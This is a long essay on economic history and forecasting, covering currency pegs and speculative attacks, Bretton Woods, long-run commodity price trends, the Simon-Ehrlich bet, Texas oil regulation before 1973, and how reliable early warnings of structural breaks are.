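| 12 | 0 | 100 | 1.20 |

A run in year 7 would lose money, because buyers would pay one crown for a dollar worth 0.95 crowns the next day. If everybody waited until year 9, anyone who bought dollars just before the peg ended would gain 5 percent overnight. People would therefore try to buy a little earlier than everyone else, until the gain disappeared in year 8. The central bank then loses its last 20 million dollars at once, although the government has done nothing new that day and the reserves had seemed enough for four more years.

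Now suppose that the authorities will stop selling dollars before the reserves reach zero, or will borrow dollars to go on selling after that. They keep this limit to themselves. By the same arithmetic, the run comes when reserves are 20 million above the limit:

| Authorities give up when reserves reach | The run comes when reserves are | Year of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 35 million | 5 |
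| 0 | 20 million | 8 |
| 30 million below zero, after borrowing | 10 million below zero | 14 |

An outsider who knew exactly how large the reserves were and how fast they were falling still could not tell whether the run would come in year 5 or year 14. The date would also move if the government changed how much it borrowed. If it stopped borrowing in year 3, there might be no run at all.

Later models weaken the link between figures and dates further. Maurice Obstfeld showed in 1986 that a run can cause the policy that justifies it. Suppose the government in the example creates no new crowns while the peg holds, so reserves stay at 15 million, but would create 5 million a year if the peg failed. The peg could last forever if nobody runs, but if everyone does, the dollar rises to 1.05 crowns and the runners profit. Either outcome is possible with the same figures, depending on what people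 expect each other to do.

The economist Willem Buiter drew the most sweeping conclusion in a comment on Garber's paper. Even without speculators, chance swings in supply and demand will eventually exhaust any limited reserve, just as a gambler with limited funds who plays long enough goes broke. Pegs of this kind are therefore bound to fail. This is probably the safest prediction anyone can make about a fixed price, but it doesn't include a date.

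### How much were governments willing to lose?

When the United States stopped selling gold in August 1971, it still had about 11 billion dollars' worth. Garber concludes that the losses of 1968 had left it willing to sell little more, and that in 1971 it was prepared to give up little beyond the gold it had recently bought back from France. Until 1968, US law also set what looked like a public limit, by requiring the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to hold gold against the banknotes it issued. Monnet considers that rule unrelated to the attacks on the dollar.

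Outsiders could not see the Gold Pool's limits either, because its members kept their losses and their ceiling on sales secret. The ceiling rose from an initial $270 million to $520 million by October 1967, $1,370 million in November and $2,570 million in February 1968. A speculator who had learned the October figure would have underestimated the final one by a factor of about five.

The London gold price gave a public signal for a time. It averaged 35.08 dollars from late 1962 until September 1964, when a sterling crisis began, then 35.13 until mid-1966 and 35.18 after that. These movements were tiny, but they followed the right sequence. Bordo and colleagues also find that the gold price tended to rise when traders marked down sterling for delivery in three months, but this relation explained only about 1 percent of the daily variation in the gold price between 1961 and the devaluation.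 In the months when an observer most needed the signal, the price reached the Pool's ceiling and stopped moving, and the pressure showed up only in the Pool's secret sales.

After 1968 the limit on the system became the number of dollars that foreign central banks would accept. They could always create more of their own money to buy dollars, but they risked inflation at home and a loss when the dollar fell. Germany's money supply grew by 12 percent in 1971, against 6.8 percent before the inflow of dollars, and its inflation rate rose from 1.8 percent in 1969 to 5.3 percent in 1971. Foreign authorities took on up to 70 billion dollars before they gave up. In 1978 Triffin admitted that he had been "totally wrong" about how large the US deficits could grow, and how long they could last, before foreign central bankers refused to absorb them.

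Krugman doubted that the theory explained this case at all. At the conference where Garber presented the paper, Krugman called speculative attack models "parables" and said the real cause was the need for the dollar to fall against other currencies. The economist Fred Bergsten agreed, arguing that US officials wanted a cheaper dollar to improve the trade balance and used the threat of a run as an excuse. Garber replied that the two accounts were compatible, since a government that wants to devalue will spend less on defending its currency. That seems right, and it makes dating harder still, because a forecaster in 1970 had to guess whether American officials would want to keep the promise as well as whether they could.

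### Was Triffin right for the right reason?

Bordo and McCauley think Triffin's fame rests partly on luck. He expected a shortage of reserves and falling prices, but the world got too many dollars and rising prices. From 1965 the Federal Reserve kept credit easy while the government spent more on the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programs. US inflation rose from under 2 percent that year to more than 5 percent in 1970. Bordo and McCauley argue that Bretton Woods could have survived if the US had kept to the policies of the Eisenhower and early Kennedy years, which had been politically possible.

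In 1966 the economists Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant described the United States as a bank for the rest of the world. Europeans put money into American banks, where it was easy to withdraw, and American investors put money into European factories. The United States sold more abroad than it bought throughout the 1960s, so foreigners' growing dollar claims were not a sign that it was living beyond its means. A bank can operate for a long time with little cash if its depositors trust it. Triffin's side answered that depositors sometimes panic, and that this bank had no lender to turn to if they did.

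Garber agrees with Bordo and McCauley more than the remark about accurate prediction suggests. Garber concludes that the growth of claims relative to gold did not bring down the fixed exchange rates, and that the basic system would have remained intact if American policy had been less inflationary. Inflation after 1965 helped cause the collapse, and it could not have appeared in the 1960 figures.

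Triffin has a better case on the gold price, which was more fragile than the exchange rates. Industry and jewelers wanted more gold as incomes rose, while the fixed price of 35 dollars an ounce discouraged mining. World gold production leveled off in the mid-1960s and fell in 1966, the year the Pool became a net seller. Low inflation would have slowed this squeeze but not ended it. Using a model of the gold market, Michael Bordo and Barry Eichengreen estimated in 1998 that stable American policy might have kept Bretton Woods going for another decade or so. Triffin was right that the promise to sell gold at 35 dollars could not last, but wrong about what would end it and what would follow.

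### What eleven years' notice was worth

An undated warning matters more to planners making longer commitments. Suppose someone in 1960 had put the chance that Bretton Woods would collapse at one in eleven each year. The risk of a collapse during a one-year dollar contract would then have been 9 percent, small enough for most firms to ignore. Over ten years it would have been 61 percent, high enough to make a clause sharing the loss from a change in exchange rates well worth negotiating.

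Acting on the warning immediately could be expensive, because a central bank that swapped its dollars for gold in 1960 gave up interest. At 4 percent a year, 100 dollars would have grown to 154 by 1971. In gold, it was worth 109 at the official price set that December, and 121 at the price of February 1973. The private price later went far higher, but the members of the Pool had agreed in 1968 not to sell on the private market. An investor who moved out of silver in 1871 would have lost far less while waiting.

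Governments had more to gain from early notice because they could try to prevent the collapse. Triffin thought their defenses had postponed it much longer than expected. They also used the time to create the new reserve money that Triffin had called for. They began technical studies in October 1963 and agreed on the details in 1969, and the International Monetary Fund issued the first of the new reserves, called special drawing rights, in January 1970. These were meant to end a shortage of reserves, but when they arrived, nineteen months before the United States stopped selling gold, central banks in Europe and Japan already had more dollars than they wanted.

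## Which commodity price trends ended, and were there signs?

In 1950 two economists, Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer, separately argued that the prices of raw materials such as wheat, copper and rubber fall over the long run relative to the prices of manufactured goods. Many governments in poor countries based their plans on this Prebisch–Singer hypothesis. If it was right, a country that kept exporting coffee and importing machines would have to sell more and more coffee for each machine, so it ought to build its own factories. Economists still disagree about whether the trend ended, partly because they disagree about whether it existed.

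### Why Prebisch and Singer expected prices to fall

Part of the argument is that demand for raw materials grows more slowly than demand for manufactured goods, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, and manufacturers learn to use less raw material or replace it with synthetics.

The other part is about who keeps the gains from better methods. Suppose coffee growers and machine makers both learn to produce twice as much per hour. Many small growers compete with one another, so the price of coffee falls by half. A few large manufacturers with unionized workers can hold their price and pay out the gain as wages and profits. A machine now costs twice as much coffee, even though both groups improved equally.

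If every shock to a price is permanent, the price can drift a long way in one direction by chance, and ordinary tests often mistake the drift for a trend. In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010) tested the prices of 25 commodities from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first, using methods that work whether or not shocks are permanent. Eleven showed a significant downward trend over all or part of the period.

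In *Trends and Cycles in Real Commodity Prices*, a later study of prices from 1650 to 2010, the same researchers found a downward trend over the whole period, with breaks around 1820, 1872 and 1946. The decline continued after each break, mostly at a steeper rate. It began more than a century before large factories and trade unions, so Prebisch and Singer's account of wages and market power can explain only its later part. Harvey and colleagues think technology fits the pattern better.

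### How much depends on the starting year, the weights and the price index

Jacks (2018), in *From boom to bust*, reached a different answer using prices for 40 commodities, which together accounted for $8.72 trillion of production in 2011. Many of the series begin in 1850, but the main analysis covers 1900 to 2015. Jacks divides each inflation-adjusted price into a long-run trend, cycles of 20 to 70 years and shorter swings. The combined trend rose by 23 percent from 1900, 34 percent from 1950 and 6 percent from 1975. In an update to 2023, described in Princeton University's *From boom to bust*, the three increases are 41, 47 and 16 percent.

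The average hides large differences. These are Jacks's estimates of how far the long-run trend in each price had moved by 2015:

| Commodity | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | +339% | +152% | +82% |
| Beef | +82% | +13% | −32% |
| Tin | +8% | −28% | −32% |
| Copper | −29% | +7% | 0% |
| Potash | −79% | +8% | +91% |
| Wheat | −81% | −77% | −59% |
| Rubber | −95% | −63% | −44% |

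Wheat and rubber prices fell whichever starting year is used, though the size of the fall varies. The price of potash, a mineral used in fertilizer, collapsed if measured from 1900 but nearly doubled if measured from 1975. In general, Jacks finds that crops became cheaper over the twentieth century, while oil, gas and precious metals became more expensive. Some other metals and minerals rose in price and others fell.

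Oil made up more than a third of the value of commodity production in 2011, so an index weighted by production mostly follows oil, and one that leaves oil out mostly follows crops and metals. Paul Cashin and John McDermott reported in 2002 that real commodity prices had been falling by about 1 percent a year since the mid-nineteenth century. Jacks explains the disagreement mainly by their choice of 18 commodities, all metals or crops such as cotton and coffee, which they weighted by imports rather than production.

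The measured increase in prices also depends on which year's weights are used. With an earlier data set of 32 commodities up to 2013, Jacks found that prices had risen by 166 percent since 1900 with 1975 weights and by 245 percent with 2011 weights. Jacks prefers the 1975 weights because the 2011 weights favor commodities that had recently become expensive. But even with 1975 weights, the increase was only 23 percent in the published data set, which added eight commodities and two years of sharply falling prices.

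Economists also have to choose a price index to adjust for inflation. O'Connor and Orsmond (2007), of Australia's central bank, found that commodity prices fell more over the past century relative to all goods and services than relative to manufactured goods, the comparison Prebisch and Singer made. Jacks, however, found that replacing US consumer prices with manufacturing prices made little difference.

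The usual price indexes may also be wrong. Cuddington (2010) recounts in *Long-term trends in the Real real prices of primary commodities* that, after an official report in 1996, economists widely accepted that American price indexes overstate inflation. If an index overstated inflation by 1 percent a year for a century, a commodity whose true real price never changed would seem to have become 63 percent cheaper. When Svedberg and Tilton (2005) corrected the index for copper in *The Real, real price of nonrenewable resources*, the strong downward trend in the metal's real price disappeared with a small correction and became an upward trend with a larger one.

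The evidence supports a long decline in prices for most crops, and in Jacks's data that decline had not ended by 2015. For commodities as a whole, the evidence does not establish a steady trend that could break. Many people probably mistook a cycle for a break. In the combined index, Jacks dates one complete cycle from 1903 to 1932, which he connects with industrialization in America, and another from 1965 to 1996, which he connects with industrialization in Europe and Japan. A third began in 1996 with China's growth and peaked in 2010.

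Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, notes that most tests up to the late 1990s supported a downward trend in commodity prices, and that the late 1990s were a low point in the cycle. A forecaster who extended that trend from 1999 would have missed the boom of the 2000s. Prices fell again after 2010, so treating the boom as permanent would also have been a mistake. The horse breeders of the 1920s, by contrast, mistook a permanent decline for part of a cycle.

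Jacks's method put the trend for 2010 16 percent higher when the data ended that year than when they ran to 2015. A forecaster in 2010 would have worked with the higher figure.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarce and expensive. The economist Julian Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes, and offered to bet on it. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and they bet on $200 worth of each. If the real price of the metals was higher after ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it was lower, Ehrlich would. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07.

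Sources disagree about whether the metals' dollar prices fell between 1980 and 1990. *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (Cato Unbound, 2021) reports that metals costing $1,000 in 1980 cost $1,003.93 in 1990. Kirchner writes that all five prices fell even before adjusting for inflation. The size of the check supports the first version. Consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent, so metals that kept pace with inflation would have cost about $1,580. Subtracting $1,003.93 from $1,580 gives $576.07, the exact amount of the check. That is a real fall of about 36 percent, and inflation accounts for all of it.

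Simon's victory became a standard story in economics textbooks as evidence that resources don't run short. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, repeated the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them, and 59.5 percent of the 25-year periods. The 1980s were among the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

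These percentages look more precise than they are. The periods 1997–2007 and 1998–2008 have nine years in common, so one boom decides many bets at once, and 109 years contain only ten separate decades. Other reasonable versions of the bet give other winners:

- Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) used one bet per decade and scored each metal separately. The two men would each have won about half.
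- HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, from a website that promotes Simon's view, measured prices in hours of blue-collar work instead of dollars. Since wages grew faster than consumer prices, this makes metals look cheaper over time, and Simon wins 54.2 percent of the bets.
- Kirchner used Jacks's 42 commodities instead of five metals. Simon wins the 1980s and would have won again in the 1990s.

Since 1900, world output has grown about 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel, while the real prices of the five metals in the bet have fluctuated around roughly the same level. This counts against Ehrlich's theory, which implied a large price rise over such a period. The 1990 result could not have shown this, because it mostly reflected when the bet began. Prices of the five metals were falling from their 1970s boom, and a bet made in 1998 would have given Ehrlich the best result of the century.

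### How Texas kept the price of oil steady

The stable price of oil did end, and an institution had been maintaining it. In the late 1920s the new Hendrick oilfield in Texas was producing so much that its oil sold for 10 cents a barrel. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that originally regulated railways, limited the field to 150,000 barrels a day, a fifth of what it could produce. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, the price rose and steadied within a year, although many drillers defied the order.

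The commission went on to limit output across the state by setting a monthly "allowable", the share of their capacity that wells could produce. This could work because the commission controlled 35 to 45 percent of American oil and gas from 1930 to the 1970s, according to *Origins of the Texas Railroad Commission's Power to Control Production of Petroleum* (2011). A federal law of 1935 backed up the state limits. Washington also limited imports of cheap foreign oil. In the 1960s it capped them at 20 percent of demand east of the Rocky Mountains, a former supply planner recalls in a World Oil commentary, *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities*.

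The limits were meant to keep prices from falling, but they also left Texas with spare capacity, oil that its wells could produce at short notice but did not. This kept prices from rising much in an emergency. Suppose Texas wells can produce 4 million barrels a day and buyers want 2.4 million at the current price. The commission sets the allowable at 60 percent of capacity. If a war abroad removes 0.8 million barrels a day from the market, the commission raises the allowable to 80 percent, and the price needn't change.

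Now suppose demand has grown until the allowable is 100 percent, and another war removes another 0.8 million barrels. Texas has no spare output to add, so buyers must use less. If the loss is 5 percent of the oil they use, and a 10 percent price rise cuts their use by only 1 percent in the first months, the price has to rise by more than half.

This system coped with several emergencies. During the Second World War, Texas supplied 80 percent of the increase in American oil production, according to the library's *The Power Years*. When Arab producers stopped selling oil to some Western countries during their war with Israel in 1967, the embargo failed because other producers could make up the loss.

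### The signs in Texas

American oil production peaked about 1970. Oil & Gas Journal's *Price-supply curve explains US production below 1970s' peaks* (2005) reports that it had not regained that level 35 years later, though prices had been much higher. Demand kept growing as output from existing fields declined. On March 16, 1972, the Texas Railroad Commission set the next month's production allowable at 100 percent. According to The Texas Observer (2008), this amounted to an admission that the state's wells had reached their limit.

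The allowable was one of the best leading indicators in any of these cases. The commission announced it each month, and anyone could interpret it without a statistical model. It directly measured what kept the price steady, and it reached its limit nineteen months before the price broke. The price gave no warning because the system adjusted output to hold it steady. The gold–silver ratio had been uninformative for a similar reason, since changes in the mix of French coin kept it steady.

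Spare capacity was also disappearing elsewhere, though this was harder to see. In *The Energy Crises of the 1970s*, a collection edited by Bösch and Graf (2014), the historian Nuno Luis Madureira examined what Western governments and companies knew before 1973. Libya cut its production from 3.7 to 2.9 million barrels a day during 1970, after a study reported that its fields were losing pressure. Kuwait's government froze production after members of parliament accused the foreign companies of overstating the country's reserves.

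Saudi Arabia made up for much of this by raising output from 3.2 million barrels a day in January 1970 to 8.3 million in September 1973. But pressure in its fields was falling, and in the months before the war the operating company was already lowering its forecasts. Western governments saw Libya's cuts as a bargaining tactic and learned of the Saudi problems mainly from US Senate hearings after the crisis.

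Official forecasts changed little. In the early 1970s, European planners expected oil to cost between 3 and 4.50 dollars a barrel in 1985, in 1971 prices. They thought the 1971 Tehran and Tripoli agreements would keep prices stable for at least five years. After the two price shocks of the 1970s, the 1985 average was about 10 dollars in the same prices.

### Akins against Adelman

In April 1973, James Akins, who directed fuels and energy policy at the US State Department, published "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here" in *Foreign Affairs*. With that title, he acknowledged that earlier alarms had been false. Akins spoke Arabic and knew the governments of the oil states well. In Madureira's summary, he argued that raising production no longer served those governments' interests. They already earned more than they could usefully spend, inflation and the falling dollar were eroding their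 savings, and oil left in the ground would keep its value better. Anger at American support for Israel gave them another reason not to do the United States a favor by pumping more.

The economist Morris Adelman, whose book *The World Petroleum Market* came out in 1972, denied that there was a real shortage. The world had plenty of oil that cost far less to produce than it sold for, so only cooperation among the sellers could hold the price up. Adelman expected that cooperation to fail once governments or their national companies sold the oil themselves, because they would compete for customers and prices would fall. Many officials and executives shared this view, though some experts in government energy agencies called it "rosy" because it gave too little weight to what the producing countries wanted.

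Akins and Adelman disagreed more about how producers would behave than about geology. Adelman was right that the world was not running out of oil, and prices fell steeply in the mid-1980s, when cooperation among exporters weakened. But this came more than a decade after the shock. Large reserves don't help buyers in the short run if their owners choose not to pump, and after 1972 Texas producers could not pump more to make up the difference. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had modeled itself on the Texas Railroad Commission and took advice from the commission's former engineers, according to Phenomenal World (2020).

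Shell's planners, led by Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, reached Akins's conclusion using a different method. They estimated how much income each oil state could absorb, how fast it was using up its reserves and what it would gain from producing more. By May 1973 they had dropped their other scenarios and were planning for a sharp price rise. Shell's managers listened, but Akins got little support in Washington. According to Time's *What Went Wrong*, President Nixon sent Congress a message on energy in April 1973 but rejected talk of an immediate crisis.

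### What spare capacity did not foretell

Even the people who foresaw the rise in oil prices expected it to be slower and smaller. Akins and the Shell planners thought the price would double to about 5 dollars a barrel by 1975 and reach 7 or 8 dollars by 1985. Shell's planners expected the trouble to start around 1975, when the Tehran and Tripoli agreements were due to expire. Instead, the price rose about fourfold within months, starting in October 1973. Madureira cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that this was more than 37 standard deviations from the normal change. The figure is that large mostly because the price had moved so little while Texas controlled it. Anyone who used it to judge the odds was relying on a distribution that no longer applied, as investment managers did in the financial crisis.

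The date of the 1973 oil price rise depended on decisions that Egypt had hidden. Between April and October 1972, President Anwar Sadat prepared for war while Egyptian officials talked of peace, spread rumors that their equipment was in poor repair and passed off troop movements as exercises. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. The United States began flying supplies to Israel on October 13, and on October 16 and 17 Arab oil ministers in Kuwait raised the price, cut production and announced an embargo.

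Western governments had considered the possibility of an oil embargo because they remembered the one in 1967, but they had not prepared for production cuts, which mattered much more. Buyers could get around the embargo by exchanging cargoes with other countries, but the cuts took about 5 million barrels a day off the market. Analysts had assumed that exporters would never cut output because they needed the money. They overlooked the possibility that exporters could earn more by selling less oil at a much higher price.

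The 100 percent allowable in Texas showed that the United States could no longer offset a loss of supply, so any serious loss would push the price up sharply. It did not show who would cut supply, or when. Some economists would also take it as a sign that the price was already due to rise. Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argue that demand had already outgrown the supply available at the old price and that long-term contracts were delaying the adjustment. They point out that the prices of other industrial commodities rose about as much in 1973 and 1974 without any embargo.

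If they are right, the price would have risen soon even without a war, as Akins and Shell's planners also believed. Their argument explains the direction of the change better than its timing, because the price had stayed low through more than a year of full production in Texas and then jumped within days of the Kuwait meeting.

Governments could act on warnings that gave no date by storing fuel or replacing some of their oil. In 1971 a British official estimated that storing oil in tanks cost about 3 pounds per ton a year, and that underground storage or extra coal stocks cost about 1 pound. Replacing a ton of oil with coal or nuclear power cost between 2 and 4 pounds a year. France's planners recommended raising reserves from 35 days' use to 60, and Germany aimed for 90. But British oil companies resisted paying for larger stocks, and demand was growing so fast that countries had to keep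 adding storage just to cover the same number of days. These stocks would also have helped only with the embargo, since they cover a few months without supplies, while the price of oil stayed high for more than ten years.

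## How often are warnings of a break right?

Historians mostly write about regularities that ended, so famous cases are a biased sample. A history of the horse's decline can easily leave out the 1890s, when horse prices and foal births also fell but no lasting decline followed.

Finding out how often warnings are right requires counting the warnings that preceded a break, the false alarms, the breaks that came without warning, and the quiet years with neither. A history of famous breaks leaves out nearly all the quiet years and most of the false alarms. A pattern that broke only once, like the gold–silver ratio, also provides too few cases to count. Exchange rates are a better subject, because dozens of countries have tried to hold up the value of their currencies and many have failed, some of them several times.

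### The signals method for currency crises

Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a warning system that economists now call the signals method. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, describe how it works:

1. Combine each month's fall in a currency and the month's loss of reserves into one index. A crisis is a month when the index is more than three standard deviations above its average. This includes attacks that the central bank beat off by spending a lot of its reserves.
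2. Pick an indicator, such as the growth of exports, and compare each month with the same country's history. If the month is among the worst 10 percent, for example, the indicator gives a signal.
3. Count the signal as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months, and as false if it doesn't.
4. Try different cutoffs and keep the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of calm months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal.

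An indicator with a ratio of one is useless, because it gives signals as often in calm months as before a crisis. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, gives results for 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. These are the five indicators that Reinhart and colleagues rated best, with imports for comparison:

| Indicator | Pre-crisis months with a signal | Calm months with a signal | Noise-to-signal ratio |
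|---|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate far above its trend | 27% | 4% | 0.2 |
| Falling exports | 16% | 7% | 0.4 |
| Falling share prices | 13% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Falling output | 12% | 6% | 0.5 |
| Money supply growing relative to reserves | 19% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Rising imports | 9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The real exchange rate adjusts for inflation at home and abroad, so a high value means the country's goods have become expensive. It was the best indicator by this measure, but it gave no signal in nearly three-quarters of the months before a crisis.

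The ranking of indicators depends on how one counts. Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, extended the method to 28 countries and also counted the crises that had at least one signal in the two years before them. By that count, exports did very well, with a signal before 72 percent of crises, and the real exchange rate came fifteenth. The exchange rate had been too high for a long time before some crises and gave many correct signals, but it gave none before many others.

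Edison points out that these studies are also selective, usually including only countries that have had at least one crisis. Countries that never had one could add only quiet months and false alarms, so leaving them out makes the method look better. Edison expects this selection bias to be small in a large and varied sample.

Even the list of crises can change as data are added. Edison's version of the method identified five crises in Malaysia using data up to April 1995, but only one, in 1997, using data up to 1999. The 1997 crisis was so large that it raised the standard deviation for the whole period, so the earlier ones no longer counted as crises.

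### Testing the method on crises it had not seen

A method can match past crises because its designers chose indicators that happened to move before them. Berg and Pattillo therefore tested how well the method would have served a forecaster just before the Asian currency crises of 1997. They set the cutoffs with data up to April 1995 and combined the indicators into an estimated probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with low noise-to-signal ratios. They calculated this probability for 23 countries in each month from May 1995 to December 1996. Of these 460 readings, 122 came within two years before a crisis.

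| | Alarm when the probability is above 25% | Alarm when the probability is above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 83 | 6 |
| Alarms that a crisis followed | 31 (37%) | 5 (83%) |
| Pre-crisis months without an alarm | 91 of 122 | 117 of 122 |

At the higher cutoff, the system's alarms were usually right, but it missed almost every pre-crisis month. Lowering the cutoff let it catch a quarter of those months, but 63 percent of its alarms were then false. Berg and Pattillo ask in their title whether currency crises are predictable, and they answer "yes, but not very well". The result is also less certain than it would be with 460 independent readings, because a country's readings in those twenty months usually all relate to the same crisis.

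Some of the false alarms were early warnings of real crises. The system put Brazil's risk above 30 percent throughout 1996. These warnings counted as false because no crisis followed within two years, but Brazil gave up its exchange rate peg in January 1999. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, a later paper, criticizes the method for giving a signal the same score whether the crisis comes the next month or two years later.

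Alarms were right 37 percent of the time in both the older data and the new test, but they added less information in the test because crises were more common then. About 27 percent of the test months came before a crisis, compared with 18 percent of the months in the older data. If the system had performed as it did in the test but crises had been as rare as before, only about a quarter of its alarms would have been right.

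Berg and Pattillo also tested two other models from before 1997, and neither did better than guesswork. One was built to explain the crises of 1994–95, and it explained 69 percent of the differences between countries in those crises. Its best version explained 5 percent of the variation in countries' rankings in 1997.

Kaminsky judges the signals method more favorably, concluding that it could have forecast the Asian crises. In Kaminsky's version, Thailand's probability of a currency crisis rose from 20 percent in 1995 to about 100 percent in 1997, while Berg and Pattillo's version kept it below 17 percent in 1996. But Kaminsky's version dates from after the crises and adds several indicators, including short-term foreign debt, whose importance the crises had made clear. Forecasters in 1996 did not have that evidence, so Berg and Pattillo's test is closer to real forecasting. Both versions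 missed Indonesia, one of the worst-hit countries.

Rating agencies did not warn of the Asian crises, and currency traders' expectations have not helped to predict crises in general. The International Monetary Fund began tracking several warning models in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) found that one long-horizon model did better than guesswork, agency ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from private firms generally did poorly.

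### Do systems recover more slowly before they tip?

The signals method relies on data from past crises, which don't exist for a regularity that has never ended. Some scientists hope for a more general sign in critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it approaches a tipping point. If a bowl gradually flattens, a ball inside it takes longer to roll back after a push, and eventually a small push may send it over the edge.

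In the simplest model, a fixed fraction of any disturbance is left after each period:

x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + new shock

If φ is 0.5, a disturbance of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If φ is 0.9, it shrinks to 7.2, then 6.5, then 5.8. Shocks of the same size also accumulate more when φ is higher, so the series varies more. Its variance is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ², which is 1.3 times the shock variance when φ is 0.5 and 5.3 times when φ is 0.9. An observer can therefore look for slower recovery and larger swings.

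Tests on financial crashes have not confirmed that slowing down precedes them. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and three co-authors examined three American and two European stock indexes before major crashes. They found rising variability but no slowing down. They attribute the rise to shocks that grew stronger while the market was still far from any tipping point, and they warn that rising variability can also give false alarms. In 2019 Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang looked for slowing down before several financial crises, with mixed results.

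The method would have been hard to use on the cases in earlier sections. It needs many observations, but figures on wages or horses come once a year at best. It also needs a series that moves freely, and the price of oil did not move freely under the Texas Railroad Commission.

### Why most alarms of a rare event are false

Suppose breaks come in 1 percent of years. An indicator gives an alarm before 80 percent of them, and also in 10 percent of the years with no break coming. This would be a better indicator than the real exchange rate was for currencies. Over a thousand years there would be:

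- 10 years with a break coming, 8 of them with an alarm
- 990 years without one, 99 of them with an alarm

Only 8 of the 107 alarms are right, about 7.5 percent. Still, an alarm raises the chance of a break from 1 percent to 7.5 percent, and a year without one lowers it to about 0.2 percent. For half of its alarms to be right, the indicator would have to give a false alarm in only about 0.8 percent of quiet years.

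A second indicator of the same quality helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, raising the chance of a break to about 39 percent when both give an alarm. But indicators often share a cause. In the horse market of the 1920s, low prices led farmers to breed fewer foals, so low prices and few births were closer to one warning than two. The growing list of jobs a tractor could do was much more independent evidence.

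At a 7.5 percent chance of a break, a precaution that fully prevents the loss pays on average if the loss would be more than about 13 times the cost of the precaution. An investor in 1871 could swap silver bonds for gold ones for very little, so a weak warning was enough. Replacing a country's oil with coal and nuclear power cost more and needed a stronger warning.

### What age alone implies

The 1 percent in this example was invented, and a real forecaster needs a base rate from somewhere. If nothing else is known about a pattern, its age gives one. A simple version of the reasoning behind Laplace's rule puts the chance that a pattern of age n lasts at least m more years at

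n / (n + m)

A 200-year-old pattern would then have a 200/220 chance of lasting another 20 years, and therefore about a 9 percent chance of ending within that time. A 50-year-old pattern would have a 29 percent chance of ending within 20 years.

The formula follows if the pattern has the same risk of ending every year, nobody knows how large that risk is, and every level of risk seemed equally likely at the start. It also assumes that the observer is looking at a random moment in the pattern's life. That assumption fails when someone studies a pattern because people have started to worry about it, and the pattern's age then makes it seem safer than it is.

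The chance that an alarm is right depends on the horizon. Suppose breaks occur in 9 percent of 20-year periods, and an indicator catches 80 percent of them but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the periods without one. An alarm then means about a 44 percent chance of a break within 20 years. But this indicator is much stricter than the earlier one, because an indicator with an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year has an 88 percent chance of giving at least one in 20 years without a break.

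A forecaster who knows what holds a pattern in place should rely on that rather than on the pattern's age. When the Berlin mint stopped coining silver in July 1871, the French ratio was 68 years old, and by the formula it had only a 3 percent chance of ending by September 1873. Anyone who knew that the ratio depended on France, and that Germany was about to sell its silver, had good reason to put the chance much higher. When Texas wells reached full production in March 1972, the state's control of the oil price was about 40 years old. By age alone, it had about a 4 percent chance of ending within the next nineteen months.

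Knowing the mechanism can also make a pattern look safer. In the middle of 1960 the Bretton Woods system had been in full operation for about a year and a half. Based on its age alone, it had only a 12 percent chance of lasting until August 1971, but the size of the American gold stock was a reason to put the chance higher.

But a mechanism can mislead if the theory behind it is incomplete. Ricardo's detailed account of why wages could not keep rising left out coal. A mechanism is most useful when it identifies something people can check, such as who must keep buying silver or how much spare capacity is left. If nobody can check it, the pattern's age should count for more.

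### Why tests confirm a break late

Suppose a yearly figure varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and its average then drops to 95. After n years, the average of the new figures has a standard error of 10/√n. It takes 16 years for the drop of 5 to be twice that error, but only one year for a drop of 20. Small breaks can therefore take a long time to confirm, even when the tester knows the date of the break.

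The tester usually doesn't know the date of the break, which makes the delay worse. A standard test compares the data before and after each possible date, so it needs enough data on both sides. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) note in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* that such tests typically set aside the last 5 to 15 percent of observations and assume that no break occurred in them. In a 200-year series, the test therefore can't place a break in the last 10 to 30 years.

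Forecasters can instead monitor for a break by adding up the model's forecast errors as each new figure arrives. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel until a break, after which most have the same sign and the sum drifts away from zero. Testing every month will eventually produce a false alarm by chance, so forecasters have to set a higher limit for the sum than they would for a single test. This makes small breaks harder to detect.

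Leading indicators do not remove the delay. Castle and colleagues point out that if a forecaster uses one series to predict a break in another, the first series must itself have broken earlier. Recognizing that earlier break also takes time. At first, a break in the newest figure looks just like a data error that statisticians may later correct.

### Forecasting after a break

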